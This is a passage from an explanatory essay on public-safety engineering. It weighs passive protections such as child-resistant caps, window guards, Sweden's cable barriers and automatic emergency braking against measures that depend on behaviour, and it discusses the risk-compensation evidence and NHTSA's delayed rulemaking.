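Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, tried to separate the effect of the caps from these other changes. He calculated children's yearly death rate from oral prescription drugs for 1964 through 1992. He then used a regression to estimate what the rate would have been from 1974 on without the caps, accounting for how much medicine people took and the long decline in children's accidental deaths. He estimated that the caps had lowered the rate by up to 1.4 deaths per million children,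 or 45 percent, which is about 24 deaths a year. A similar study of aspirin found a 34 percent reduction, or about 90 fewer deaths between 1973 and 1990. The commission's staff combined the two results and estimated in 2005 that the caps had saved more than 900 children.

Deaths among children from all poisons reached a low of 17 in 2018, then rose to 97 in 2022 and 90 in 2023. A category consisting mainly of narcotics accounts for 66 of the 2023 deaths, and all other poisons account for 24. Many of the 66 deaths probably involved illicit fentanyl, which doesn't come in child-resistant packaging.

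### Who has to act

A cap is passive protection for the child but active protection for the adult, who has to close the bottle after every dose.

Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues (2020), in *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, questioned 4,496 people who had called five poison centers because a young child had got into pills. In 51.5 percent of the cases involving prescription drugs, the pills were already out of their original package. Of the pills that people had moved to another container, two-thirds were in pill organizers and a fifth in plastic bags. People usually moved a grandparent's pills to help the grandparent remember to take them. These figures can't show how often caps fail, because no one calls a poison center when a cap keeps a child out. But they show how adults lose the protection, since even a cap that did well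 in testing can't protect a child from pills that have been moved to an organizer.

Engineers can relieve the adult of some of this work. A flow restrictor, a small valve in the neck of a liquid medicine bottle, slows the liquid even when someone has left the cap off. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids* reports that the valves cost pennies apiece and that worries about even that cost delayed their adoption.

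Window guards need even less attention, because once installed they work whether or not a parent is watching. In 1976 New York became the first American city to require them in apartments with young children. The building's owner has to install them wherever a child of ten or younger lives, according to Toprani, Robinson and colleagues of the city's health department. New York City (2026) reports that hundreds of children a year had been falling from windows and that 24 died in 1976. Falls dropped by more than half in under three years. In 2025 there were four falls and no deaths.

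The city had also been teaching parents about falls and giving out free guards since the early 1970s, so the law may not deserve all the credit. A comparison with the rest of the state gives it some support. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Columbia Study Shows Ethnic Disparities In Injuries Due To Falls From Buildings* reports that researchers in 2004 attributed the city's lower rate to the guards, since rates elsewhere in the state were closer to the national average. Some landlords still don't comply, and CBS News reported in 2026 that the city had issued about 7,000 window-guard violations in the year to June 2025. But window guards are easier to enforce than the careful use of pill bottles, because a landlord installs them once and an inspector can check them, while nobody can check whether a grandmother closed her bottle last night.

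### Viscusi's lulling effect

In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (1985) found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products that got safety caps, and a rise for related products that did not. He argued that parents trusted the caps too much, left bottles open, and became less careful with other medicines, which he called a "lulling effect."

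A person with arthritis may leave a cap off because the bottle is hard to open, rather than out of overconfidence, and an easier cap would help. It would not help if parents take less care because they think the bottle is childproof, which is risk compensation.

Other researchers found large benefits from the same caps. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* (1979) compared poisonings before the requirement with those two to three years after it, and estimated a reduction of 45 to 55 percent for baby aspirin and 40 to 45 percent for other aspirin. The studies disagree partly because they treat the existing trend differently. Aspirin poisonings were already falling before 1972, so a simple before-and-after comparison includes some reduction that would have happened without the caps. Viscusi applied a stricter test by looking for a drop below the existing trend, but this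 assumes that the earlier decline would have continued at the same pace without caps. Rodgers allowed for the long-term trend and still found a substantial fall in deaths from prescription drugs.

The rise in poisonings from uncapped products also has another possible explanation. Acetaminophen, sold as Tylenol, was replacing aspirin in many homes during the 1970s and didn't need a safety cap until 1980. More children would have got into it even if their parents had been as careful as before. Viscusi conceded that he couldn't separate the effect of the regulation from other changes in behavior during that decade.

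He also pointed to the growing share of aspirin poisonings that came from open bottles. That share can grow without any change in parents' habits. Suppose 100 children a year are poisoned by aspirin, 40 from open bottles and 60 from closed ones. If caps prevent 40 of the closed-bottle poisonings, open bottles will account for 40 of the remaining 60, or 67 percent, even though parents leave as many bottles open as before.

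The caps probably did make some people less careful, since people call them childproof even though a cap can pass the test when up to a fifth of the children open it. But it is hard to believe that this canceled the benefit. The military families in Washington knew they had safety caps, and poisonings among their children were still 87 percent below the projection.

### Peltzman on safer cars

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, had made a similar argument about cars ten years earlier, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He reasoned that the risk of death discourages fast driving, so drivers should speed up when belts and padded dashboards reduce that risk. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the new federally required devices. Peltzman asked whether the death rate had actually dropped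 below the rate expected without them.

He took yearly American data from 1947 to 1965, before the standards, and related the death rate to factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed, the share of young drivers and the cost of a crash. He then projected the rate forward to 1972 and found that the actual rate was about as high. Fewer people had died inside cars than he projected, but more pedestrians had died, as would happen if better-protected drivers were taking more risks. He concluded that the offset was "virtually complete."

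Peltzman found the pedestrian result only in the national figures over time, not when he compared states. The projection rests on 19 yearly observations and several explanatory variables, and later economists found that its result changed with the form of the equation. Rodgers's estimate for medicine caps deserves a little of the same suspicion, although field trials support it.

Leon Robertson, who had worked with Haddon, objected that national totals mix regulated cars with trucks, motorcycles and older cars. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), he compared cars built before and after the standards, all on the road from 1975 to 1978. People in the newer cars died less often, and those cars did not kill more pedestrians. Owners of old and new cars differ, so factors other than the standards could affect this comparison too. Crandall and Graham's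 *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984) found some sign that drivers compensated, but far too little to cancel the protection.

### Wilde's risk thermostat

Peltzman's theory allows an offset of any size, depending on what drivers gain and lose. The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982). He argued that people have a target level of risk, and that when driving feels safer than the target, they speed up or pay less attention until the risk is back where it was. If he is right, a safety device can reduce deaths only for a while, and a government that wants a lasting reduction has to change how much risk people want, for example by rewarding drivers who don't crash.

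One of Wilde's examples was Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Deaths fell sharply but returned to their earlier trend within about two years. Wilde thought that drivers had overestimated the danger and then corrected themselves. This is plausible, but the episode involved no protective device and shows only that frightened people drive carefully for a time.

If people's target level of risk stayed the same, traffic deaths per person should have stayed roughly level. In the United States they fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1972 to 11.5 in 2024, although people drove more. Wilde could reply that Americans now want less risk, but he had no way to measure the target apart from the crashes it was supposed to explain, so his theory could fit almost any result. Even Leonard Evans, who thought airbags were a bad bargain, rejected it.

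### Belt laws and deaths outside the car

Seat belts allow a clearer test of whether protection makes people careless, because they protect only the person wearing them. If belts make drivers reckless, injuries and deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) tested whether seat belts make drivers careless in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, using belt use and deaths in every American state from 1983 to 1997. They used the timing of the laws to isolate increases in belt use that drivers had not chosen for themselves, because careful drivers both buckle up and crash less, which would have skewed a simple comparison of states with high and low belt use. Deaths fell overall, and they found no significant rise in deaths among people outside the car. Schneier (2008), in *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating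 Behavior*, presented the study as evidence against the idea of a risk thermostat. But the study measured deaths, so it could have missed drivers taking corners a little faster and having more minor crashes.

The reduction was also significantly smaller than the official estimate. Maheshri and Winston think compensation is part of the reason. They compare estimates for belts of 40 to 60 percent, from crash tests and crash records, with estimates of roughly 10 percent from studies of state laws, including a 2024 update of Cohen and Einav's work that adds 22 years of data. They are right that crash records can't show whether belts change the number of crashes.

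But the two sets of numbers partly measure different things. If belts cut a wearer's risk of death by 45 percent and nobody drives differently, a law that raises belt use from 14 to 44 percent should reduce deaths by about 14 percent. It will achieve less if the most reckless drivers ignore it. Pedestrian deaths did not rise, which fits that explanation better than the idea that belted drivers take more risks.

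Maheshri and Winston also note that American road deaths fell by only about 2 percent between 2000 and 2023, while belt use rose from roughly 70 to 92 percent. But Americans drove nearly a fifth more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by about 18 percent. The increase in belt use alone would predict a fall of about 14 percent. Too much else changed over those years for these figures to settle whether belts make drivers careless, but they do not support a large offset.

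### The Munich taxis

The best-known evidence for compensation comes from antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so a driver can still steer while braking hard. In *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (1994), Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a Munich taxi company whose cabs were identical except that only some had these brakes.

Over three years the company's cabs had 747 crashes. Cabs with antilock brakes crashed at least as often as the others. Instruments in 20 of the cabs recorded more extreme braking in those with antilock brakes. Observers also posed as passengers on 113 rides, without knowing which brakes the cab had. They rated the drivers with antilock brakes as less careful and found that they turned more sharply, followed other cars more closely and stayed in their lanes less well.

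This is good evidence because the researchers observed the driving directly instead of inferring it from deaths. But it comes from one company, and taxi drivers have more reason to hurry than most people. The company later made its drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records, and crashes fell, so the drivers could drive more safely when they had an incentive to.

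Ordinary drivers seem to have kept part of the benefit. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, estimated that antilock brakes reduced all crashes involving cars by 6 percent but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fewer cars killed pedestrians, but more ran off the road. Drivers may have run off the road more often because they took more risks, or because they swerved in a panic and the antilock brakes kept their steering working.

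### When people compensate

James Hedlund, a former federal safety official, reviewed the evidence in *Risky Business* (2000). He concluded that people are likely to compensate when they notice a measure, when it affects them directly, and when they have both a reason and the freedom to act differently. Antilock brakes in a taxi meet all of these conditions. The driver feels them through the pedal, they change how the car handles, and a faster trip leaves time for another fare.

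An airbag doesn't change how the car handles, and nothing reminds the driver that it is there before a crash. Even a driver who thinks about it has little reason to drive less carefully, because a crash with an airbag is still painful and expensive. However, in a 2006 study, Maheshri, Winston and Fred Mannering found that riskier driving appeared to offset the safety benefits of antilock brakes and early airbags. Those early airbags were a novelty that buyers had sought out, so the owners may have been unusually aware of them.

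Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Most drivers rarely feel it working, and Farmer (2010), in *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk*, estimated that it reduced involvement in fatal crashes by a third. This suggests that whether a protection makes people careless depends more on whether they notice it than on whether it affects their control of the car.

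Experiments also suggest that noticing a change in protection matters. Streff and Geller (1988), in *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*, had people drive go-karts with or without a belt. Those with belts drove no faster than those without, but people who switched from no belt to a belt sped up relative to people who had worn one throughout. If that holds on the road, compensation should fade once wearing a belt becomes a habit.

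The evidence on bicycle helmets mostly goes against risk compensation. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen found no link between helmets and riskier behavior, three were mixed, and the two that supported compensation came from the same laboratory. Cautious people are more likely to wear helmets, which could hide some compensation in observational studies. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reported a laboratory experiment in which people in helmets took more risks in a computer game than people in baseball caps, but the game was very different from riding in traffic.

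### How much protection people give back

On this evidence, offsets are usually partial and often too small to detect. Antilock brakes come closest to a complete offset. How much an offset matters also depends on how effective the device is. If a device prevents a share *e* of the deaths in crashes, crashes have to rise by *e*/(1 − *e*) to cancel the benefit. The table shows this increase for a seat belt and for an airbag without a belt. It also includes a pedestrian, whom neither device protects. The 5 percent figure is only an illustration.

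| | Change in deaths if driving stays the same | Change in deaths if crashes rise by 5% | Rise in crashes that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belted occupant** | −45% | −42% | 82% |
| **Occupant with an airbag only** | −13% | −9% | 15% |
| **Pedestrian** | None | +5% | No benefit to cancel |

Nobody has found anything close to an 82 percent rise in crashes among people who start wearing belts. A much smaller rise would cancel the benefit of an airbag, so even modestly riskier driving would offset much of it. Any extra risk that drivers take also endangers pedestrians, who get no protection from belts or airbags.

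## Road redesign in Sweden and automatic emergency braking

In October 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Its planners assumed that drivers will always make mistakes, so they set out to build roads where a mistake doesn't kill anyone. Automatic emergency braking has the same purpose but is built into the car.

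### Who answers for a crash

Claes Tingvall, then head of safety at the Swedish road administration, did most to shape the policy. In *Vision Zero* (1999), Tingvall and Narelle Haworth set out how the policy divides responsibility. The people who design and run the road system are ultimately responsible for its safety. Road users must follow the rules. If they fail to do so through ignorance, disagreement or inability, and people get hurt, the designers must take further steps.

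Haddon wanted to set blame aside, but Vision Zero moves much of it from the driver to the designer. The designer's responsibility is more moral than legal. Swedish courts still punish reckless drivers, and the policy did not make road engineers liable for each death. But when a car crosses the center line and kills someone, the road administration is expected to ask why there was no barrier between the lanes.

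### Speed and survival

Tingvall and Haworth based their proposed top speeds on what a body can survive in a reasonably safe car. They proposed 30 km/h (19 mph) where cars mix with pedestrians, 50 km/h (31 mph) at intersections where one car can hit another from the side, and 70 km/h (43 mph) on roads where cars can collide head-on. Speeds of 100 km/h (62 mph) or more were acceptable only where neither side nor head-on collisions could happen. Under these limits, a road authority that wants faster traffic has to rebuild the road first.

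A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 50 kilometers an hour it carries 2.8 times as much as at 30. A faster car also travels farther before the driver reacts. In the table, a pedestrian steps out 44 feet ahead of a car whose driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 meters per second squared. The risks of death come from *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed* (2009), in which Rosén and Sander fitted a formula to German crashes involving adult pedestrians.

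| Speed before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (19 mph) | 44 feet | Stopped | None |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 65 feet | 35 km/h | 2% |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 91 feet | 50 km/h | 8% |
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 120 feet | 60 km/h | 18% |

At 50 kilometers an hour the car reaches the pedestrian before the driver has touched the brake.

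These risks are much lower than the ones Vision Zero's planners used. Older studies suggested that most pedestrians hit at 50 kilometers an hour would die, but their samples contained too many serious crashes. The corrected figures weaken the idea of a sharp threshold at 30 but still largely support lower speeds. An adult struck at 50 is more than five times as likely to die as one struck at 30, and older people die at lower speeds.

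### Cable barriers

Sweden had many two-lane country roads about 13 meters wide, with broad shoulders and fast traffic. Head-on crashes on them killed many people, and turning them all into motorways would have cost far too much. In 1998 engineers tried a cheaper design on a stretch of the E4 highway north of Gävle. They repainted the road as three lanes, with the middle lane alternating between directions so that drivers could overtake, and installed a steel cable barrier between opposing traffic.

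Deaths on 2+1 roads with cable barriers fell by more than three-quarters, according to Arne Carlsson's *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barrier* (2009). Sweden tended to choose busy roads with bad records, where deaths might have fallen somewhat anyway, but hardly by that much. Motorcyclist deaths also fell, although riders had feared that the cables would maim them.

Anna Vadeby's later study of narrower roads, *Traffic safety effects of narrow 2+1 roads with median barrier in Sweden* (2016), accounted for how the roads were chosen. Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 50 percent, while all crashes with injuries fell by only 21 percent. We would expect this difference if drivers kept making mistakes but hit a cable instead of an oncoming truck.

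The barrier is passive protection in Haddon's sense, and it covers every car from the day the road opens, whether the car is new or twenty years old. It also lets traffic go faster, since Sweden commonly allows 100 kilometers an hour on these roads and 80 on similar roads without a barrier. The added safety and shorter trips probably helped make the barriers popular with drivers.

### Roundabouts and lower urban limits

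A roundabout makes every driver slow down, and it replaces right-angle collisions with glancing ones. In *Crash and Injury Reduction Following Installation of Roundabouts in the United States* (2001), Retting, Persaud and colleagues studied 24 intersections converted from stop signs or traffic lights. Crashes fell by 38 percent overall, crashes with injuries by 76 percent, and crashes that killed or disabled someone by about 90 percent, though the last figure is based on few crashes. Rune Elvik's *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017) pooled 44 studies from many countries and found smaller reductions, about 65 percent for fatal crashes and 40 percent for injury crashes.

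Roundabouts slow cars, but they may be worse for cyclists and can put them where drivers don't look. Daniels, Nuyts and Wets (2008) found that injury crashes involving cyclists in Flanders rose by 27 percent after intersections became roundabouts (*The effects of roundabouts on traffic safety for bicyclists*).

Lower speed limits in towns have worked better when the street was also changed to slow drivers down. London created hundreds of 20 mph zones, mostly with speed humps and other changes that make fast driving unpleasant. Grundy, Steinbach and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Effect of 20 mph traffic speed zones on road injuries in London* that casualties fell by 42 percent beyond the general decline, with no sign that crashes had moved to neighboring streets. In British towns that only put up signs, a 2018 evaluation for the transport department found that typical speeds fell by about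 one mile an hour, with no clear change in crashes in most places.

Lower posted speed limits can reduce deaths and injuries. Wales lowered its usual urban limit from 30 to 20 mph in September 2023, and casualties on the affected kinds of road fell by about a quarter in the first year. One year is a short test, though, and a heated national debate had drawn drivers' attention to the change. In Sweden, *Traffic safety effects of new speed limits in Sweden* (Vadeby and Forsman, 2018) attributes about 14 fewer deaths a year to a cut in rural limits from 90 to 80 kilometers an hour.

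### How much of Sweden's record is passive

Sweden has always combined road design with traffic laws and enforcement. Publicity had raised seat belt use to 36 percent before a 1975 law required belts in front seats. The law raised use to around 80 percent, and it is now close to 99 percent. In 1990 Sweden cut the blood alcohol limit for drivers to 0.02 percent, a quarter of the usual American limit. Police can test any driver at random, and in some years they gave more than two million breath tests in a country of under ten million people. More than 2,000 roadside cameras photograph speeding drivers. Signs warn of each camera because the purpose is to slow traffic at dangerous places. The Swedish Transport Administration credits the cameras with saving about 20 lives a year.

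The Swedish Transport Administration tracks sober driving, seat belt use and speeding as well as the safety of roads and cars. Speeding has been its most persistent failure. It aimed to have 80 percent of traffic on state roads keep to the speed limit by 2020, but only about half did.

Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997 and about 210 in 2024. Its death rate fell by about two-thirds, to 2 per 100,000 people, while the American rate fell by about a quarter, to 11.5. The Swedish decline was uneven. The first target was no more than 270 deaths in 2007, but 471 people died that year. Deaths then fell to 266 by 2010, far too quickly for road building to explain most of the drop. A recession had reduced driving, especially by young people, and from 2010 the official count excluded suicides.

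Sweden met its next target, a maximum of 220 road deaths in 2020, with 204. The pandemic may have helped, but there were only 221 deaths in 2019. The current target is 133 by 2030, half the average for 2017 to 2019. Sweden is behind the steady decline needed to reach it, which would have brought deaths down to about 188 in 2024.

The barriers are the best evidence in this record for passive protection, because researchers could compare the same roads before and after installation. The national totals are much weaker evidence, because breath tests, seat belts, cameras, safer cars and the economy all affected them too.

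### How automatic braking works

Automatic emergency braking is mainly meant to keep a car from hitting the one ahead, which road barriers can't do. Cameras, often combined with radar, detect vehicles and people in the car's path. A computer calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the obstacle by the closing speed. When that time gets short, the system warns the driver. If the driver doesn't react, it brakes.

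Automatic emergency braking is harder at higher speeds because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, a car moving at speed v and slowing at a steady rate a must start braking when the time to collision is still v/2a. With very hard braking, at 0.9 times gravity, that is about 0.6 seconds at 25 miles an hour and about 1.6 seconds at 62. At highway speed the system must therefore detect the danger from more than 140 feet away, when the driver might still steer around it or the car ahead might still turn off. A system that brakes too readily will sometimes stop in front of traffic when there is no danger.

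### How many crashes it prevents

The best recent estimates come from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA. It links equipment records for 98 million American vehicles, from model years 2015 to 2023, with police reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic braking had 49 percent fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction was 55 percent for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42 percent for those with serious or fatal injuries. The systems may not be able to handle the fastest crashes or those with impaired drivers. There were too few deaths to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone.

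The study lacked mileage data for each car, so the researchers measured exposure to traffic by counting crashes in which a car was hit from behind. Suppose cars without automatic braking run into others 80 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 41 times. The reduction is then 1 − 41/80, or 49 percent. If sudden automatic braking causes more cars to be hit from behind, this usual method would overstate the system's benefit. A large error is unlikely, because NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports an estimate of 50 percent using recorded mileage and 48 percent using the usual method.

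The carmakers have an interest in good results, and the partnership makes decisions by consensus. But the study also counts cars whose owners had switched the system off, which should lower the estimate, and it reports some unfavorable results. Lane departure warnings alone did not significantly reduce the number of cars running off the road, and automatic braking worked less well for older drivers and in bad weather. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that equipped cars made up an unexpectedly large share of rear-end crashes on curves and wintry roads, which suggests similar weaknesses. That finding is a reason to investigate those conditions, but it does not measure how well automatic braking works in them.

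Automatic emergency braking has improved: it reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5 percent in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 percent in those from 2021 to 2023.

### Pedestrians and darkness

Cars that can also brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists had only 8.5 percent fewer injury crashes with them, and the true reduction could plausibly be from about 4 to 13 percent. The estimated reduction in serious and fatal injuries was 10 percent.

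*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) cites earlier research in which automatic emergency braking reduced pedestrian crashes by day but not at night. About 77 percent of the 7,318 pedestrians killed in the United States in 2023 died at night, according to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). If every car had today's technology and it prevented 10 percent of all pedestrian deaths, it would save roughly 730 people a year.

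Automatic emergency braking is improving quickly from a low base. In 2019 AAA, the American motoring association, drove four models at 25 miles an hour toward a dummy crossing the road at night, and none ever avoided it. In 2025 the current versions of those models avoided it 60 percent of the time. Four cars in one situation can't represent the whole market, and models differ greatly. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, which varied the lighting and the dummy's clothing, a Subaru hit the dummy in 2 percent of trials and a Honda hit it in 84 percent.

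Road workers' reflective clothing had unpredictable effects at night in AAA's tests. One car might avoid the dummy more often, while another stopped detecting it. A worker who wears a reflective jacket to be more visible to drivers may therefore be harder for some cars to detect.

### From a pledge to a federal standard

In 2016 twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that they would put automatic braking in at least 95 percent of their new vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all twenty met the goal for ordinary cars and light trucks several years ago, and that the last carmaker has now met it for heavier pickups and vans.

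The pledge set a low standard for automatic braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour. A car could therefore pass even if it hit the target at 15 miles an hour in the faster test. Slowing that much is still useful because it removes almost two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy, and many current systems do far better. The pledge did not require any braking for pedestrians.

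Congress ordered a binding standard for automatic emergency braking in November 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarizes its terms. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, brake automatically at speeds up to 90, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Most carmakers had until September 1, 2029, to comply. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

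The industry's main trade group asked NHTSA to reconsider. When the agency left the rule largely unchanged, the group's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive. The group sued in January 2025, days before the Trump administration took office. The court soon paused the case while the new administration reviewed the rule.

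On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to September 1, 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the old dates stand until the agency issues a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats' bill, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would write the 2029 date into law.

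NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

Cathy Chase heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of insurers and consumer, medical and police groups. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), she called the extension "an unnecessary delay", arguing that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that about 90 percent of new cars have some form of the technology. She also found it odd that the Transportation Department is delaying the rule while speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

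The 90 percent figure doesn't refute NHTSA's argument, because most of those systems were built for a much easier test. But NHTSA's evidence is also weak. Tests of 2025 models show only that carmakers still had work to do four years before the deadline, and the rule allowed those years so that they could do it. False alarms at highway speed are the best reason for caution, and the agency is still collecting data on them.

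A two-year delay means better automatic brakes spread through the American fleet two years later. The eventual loss is two years of their full benefit, roughly estimated at 720 lives or more from NHTSA's figures. Those deaths would be spread over decades, and there would be fewer of them if carmakers improved their systems anyway to earn good safety ratings, as many have done.

Even the original date would have brought slow results. IIHS president David Harkey said it will take several decades for 90 percent of vehicles on the road to have pedestrian braking because people are keeping cars longer, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023). Harkey wanted states and cities to improve streets and lower speeds in the meantime, because those changes bring results much faster.

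### NHTSA's overdue rules

Airbags took almost thirty years to get from first proposal to universal requirement, and such delays are still common. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules. By 2022 the agency had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). By a broader count in NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rulemaking tasks in three laws from 2012, 2015 and 2021, but only 4 of the 11 in the 2021 law.

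Some of the reasons are good. NHTSA may first have to develop an objective test, as with alcohol sensors, and it has to consider every public comment. Congress can also write confusing instructions. It asked for tire-pressure monitors that owners can reset when they rotate or replace their tires, but that nobody can reset to hide an underinflated tire. NHTSA was still working out how to do both.

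Other delays come from management and money. NHTSA said it missed several deadlines because other required rules took longer than expected. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the agency consistently followed good scheduling practices only when reviewing a rule, not during the earlier research and drafting. NHTSA's staff has since fallen from a peak of 790 in 2024 to a reported 554 in January 2026.

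Drivers sometimes leave a keyless car running in the garage without noticing, and carbon monoxide can fill the house. A device that shuts off the engine after a set time would protect them passively. NHTSA first proposed a rule on keyless ignition in 2011, and in 2021 Congress ordered it to require automatic shutoff. In December 2024 the agency was still studying how long an engine can safely idle and planned a new proposal for summer 2025. Senator Markey's office (2025) complained that none had appeared. Some carmakers have added the device on their own, but in other cars drivers still have to remember to turn off the engine.

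## When built-in protection does better than changing behavior

The results only partly support William Haddon's expectation that measures needing no action from the public would save more lives than measures that require it. The table compares ten measures, with American figures unless a cell names another place.

| Measure | Who must act, and how often | Effectiveness | Coverage | Time to general use | Resistance | Result |
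|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seat belts with belt laws** | Each occupant, every trip | 45% fewer deaths among front-seat wearers | 91% of front-seat occupants by day | 16 years from New York's law to 71% use; about 1 year in Victoria | Strong before the laws, weak now | 14,955 lives saved in 2017 |
| **Seat belt starter interlock** | Front occupants, every trip | Roughly doubled belt use | Most new cars of one model year | Never | Strong | Congress ended the requirement in 1974 |
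| **Front airbags** | Carmaker, once per car | 13% fewer deaths without a belt | Nearly every car | Almost 30 years | Mostly from carmakers | 4,330 lives saved in 2019 |
| **Random breath tests (Australia)** | Police, constantly; drivers, whenever they drink | Median of 18% fewer alcohol-related crashes across programs | One test a year for every three drivers in New South Wales | About a year | Constitutional limits in the US | A lasting drop in fatal crashes |
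| **Alcohol interlocks** | Convicted driver, every start | 67% fewer re-arrests while installed | Under a tenth of drunk drivers in fatal crashes have a recent conviction | Still partial | Many offenders never install one | Benefit ends on removal |
| **Passive alcohol detection** | Carmaker, once per car | Unknown | None | No rule five years after Congress ordered one | Strong | None yet |
| **Child-resistant caps** | An adult, after every dose | 45% lower death rate from prescription drugs | Lost when people move the pills | About 8 years | Weak, though many older people struggled with them | Over 900 children saved by 2005 |
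| **Window guards (New York City)** | Landlord, once per window | Falls down by more than half in under 3 years | Apartments with children of ten or under | A few years | Some landlords | 24 deaths in 1976, none in 2025 |
| **Cable barriers (Sweden)** | Road agency, once per road | Deaths down by over three-quarters | Every vehicle on the road | Road by road since 1998 | Motorcyclists at first | Popular with drivers |
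| **Automatic emergency braking** | Carmaker, once per car | 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | About 90% of new cars | 10 years for new vehicles, decades for all | Carmakers, over the stricter rule | Weak so far for pedestrians |

Readers can't use the effectiveness column to rank the measures because its figures cover different groups. The belt and airbag figures cover only people who had the protection when they crashed, while the figures for caps and window guards cover whole populations, including families who left the cap off. The latter figures therefore already reflect how many people had the protection.

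Who has to act is a weak predictor of how well a safety measure works. People have to buckle seat belts on every trip, yet belts save more than three times as many Americans a year as front airbags. Results also vary among measures that an organization installs once, from Sweden's barriers, which save lives, to alcohol detection, which has not yet saved any.

### Five conditions for success

Passive protection has done best where engineers knew the physical cause of the injury, the measure worked on its own, it covered nearly everyone without any effort, researchers could count the results, and the government could compel a few organizations to provide it. Sweden's cable barriers meet all five. A steel cable stops a truck from crossing into oncoming traffic whatever the driver did wrong, and a single road administration installs the barriers.

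Camera-based alcohol detection has no clear physical cause to act on, because it has to infer drunkenness from the driver's face. A breath or skin sensor would measure the alcohol itself, so it has a better chance of working once someone makes a passive one that is accurate enough.

Airbags don't work well alone. They prevent far fewer deaths than seat belts do, and designing them to protect unbelted people made them more dangerous to children and short drivers.

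Child-resistant caps protect fewer children because of ordinary household habits, such as moving a grandparent's pills to an organizer. Even airbags can leave some people unprotected, as with recalled Takata airbags that have not been repaired.

Counting matters because experts are often wrong beforehand, as regulators were about airbags. Alcohol detection would meet this condition only partly. Researchers could estimate the deaths it prevented, but no agency counts the sober people who miss a shift or can't escape a violent partner because their car won't start.

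Governments can compel drug companies to use safety caps, but not people who sell illicit fentanyl. Landlords fall in between, because inspectors can check their windows but have many landlords to cover.

A measure can meet all five conditions and still protect people less than a well-enforced law would. Seat belts protect people better than airbags once enough people wear them, and a passive device would add little to the protection that motorcycle helmet laws provide.

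### Two accounts of technological fixes

These conditions come from ten cases, mostly about cars, so the same cases can't also test them. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson reached similar conclusions by comparing vaccination with the teaching of reading. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes the three rules they published in *Nature* in 2008. First, the technology itself must contain most of the causal link between the problem and its solution. Second, people must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Third, research helps most when it improves an existing standardized technical core.

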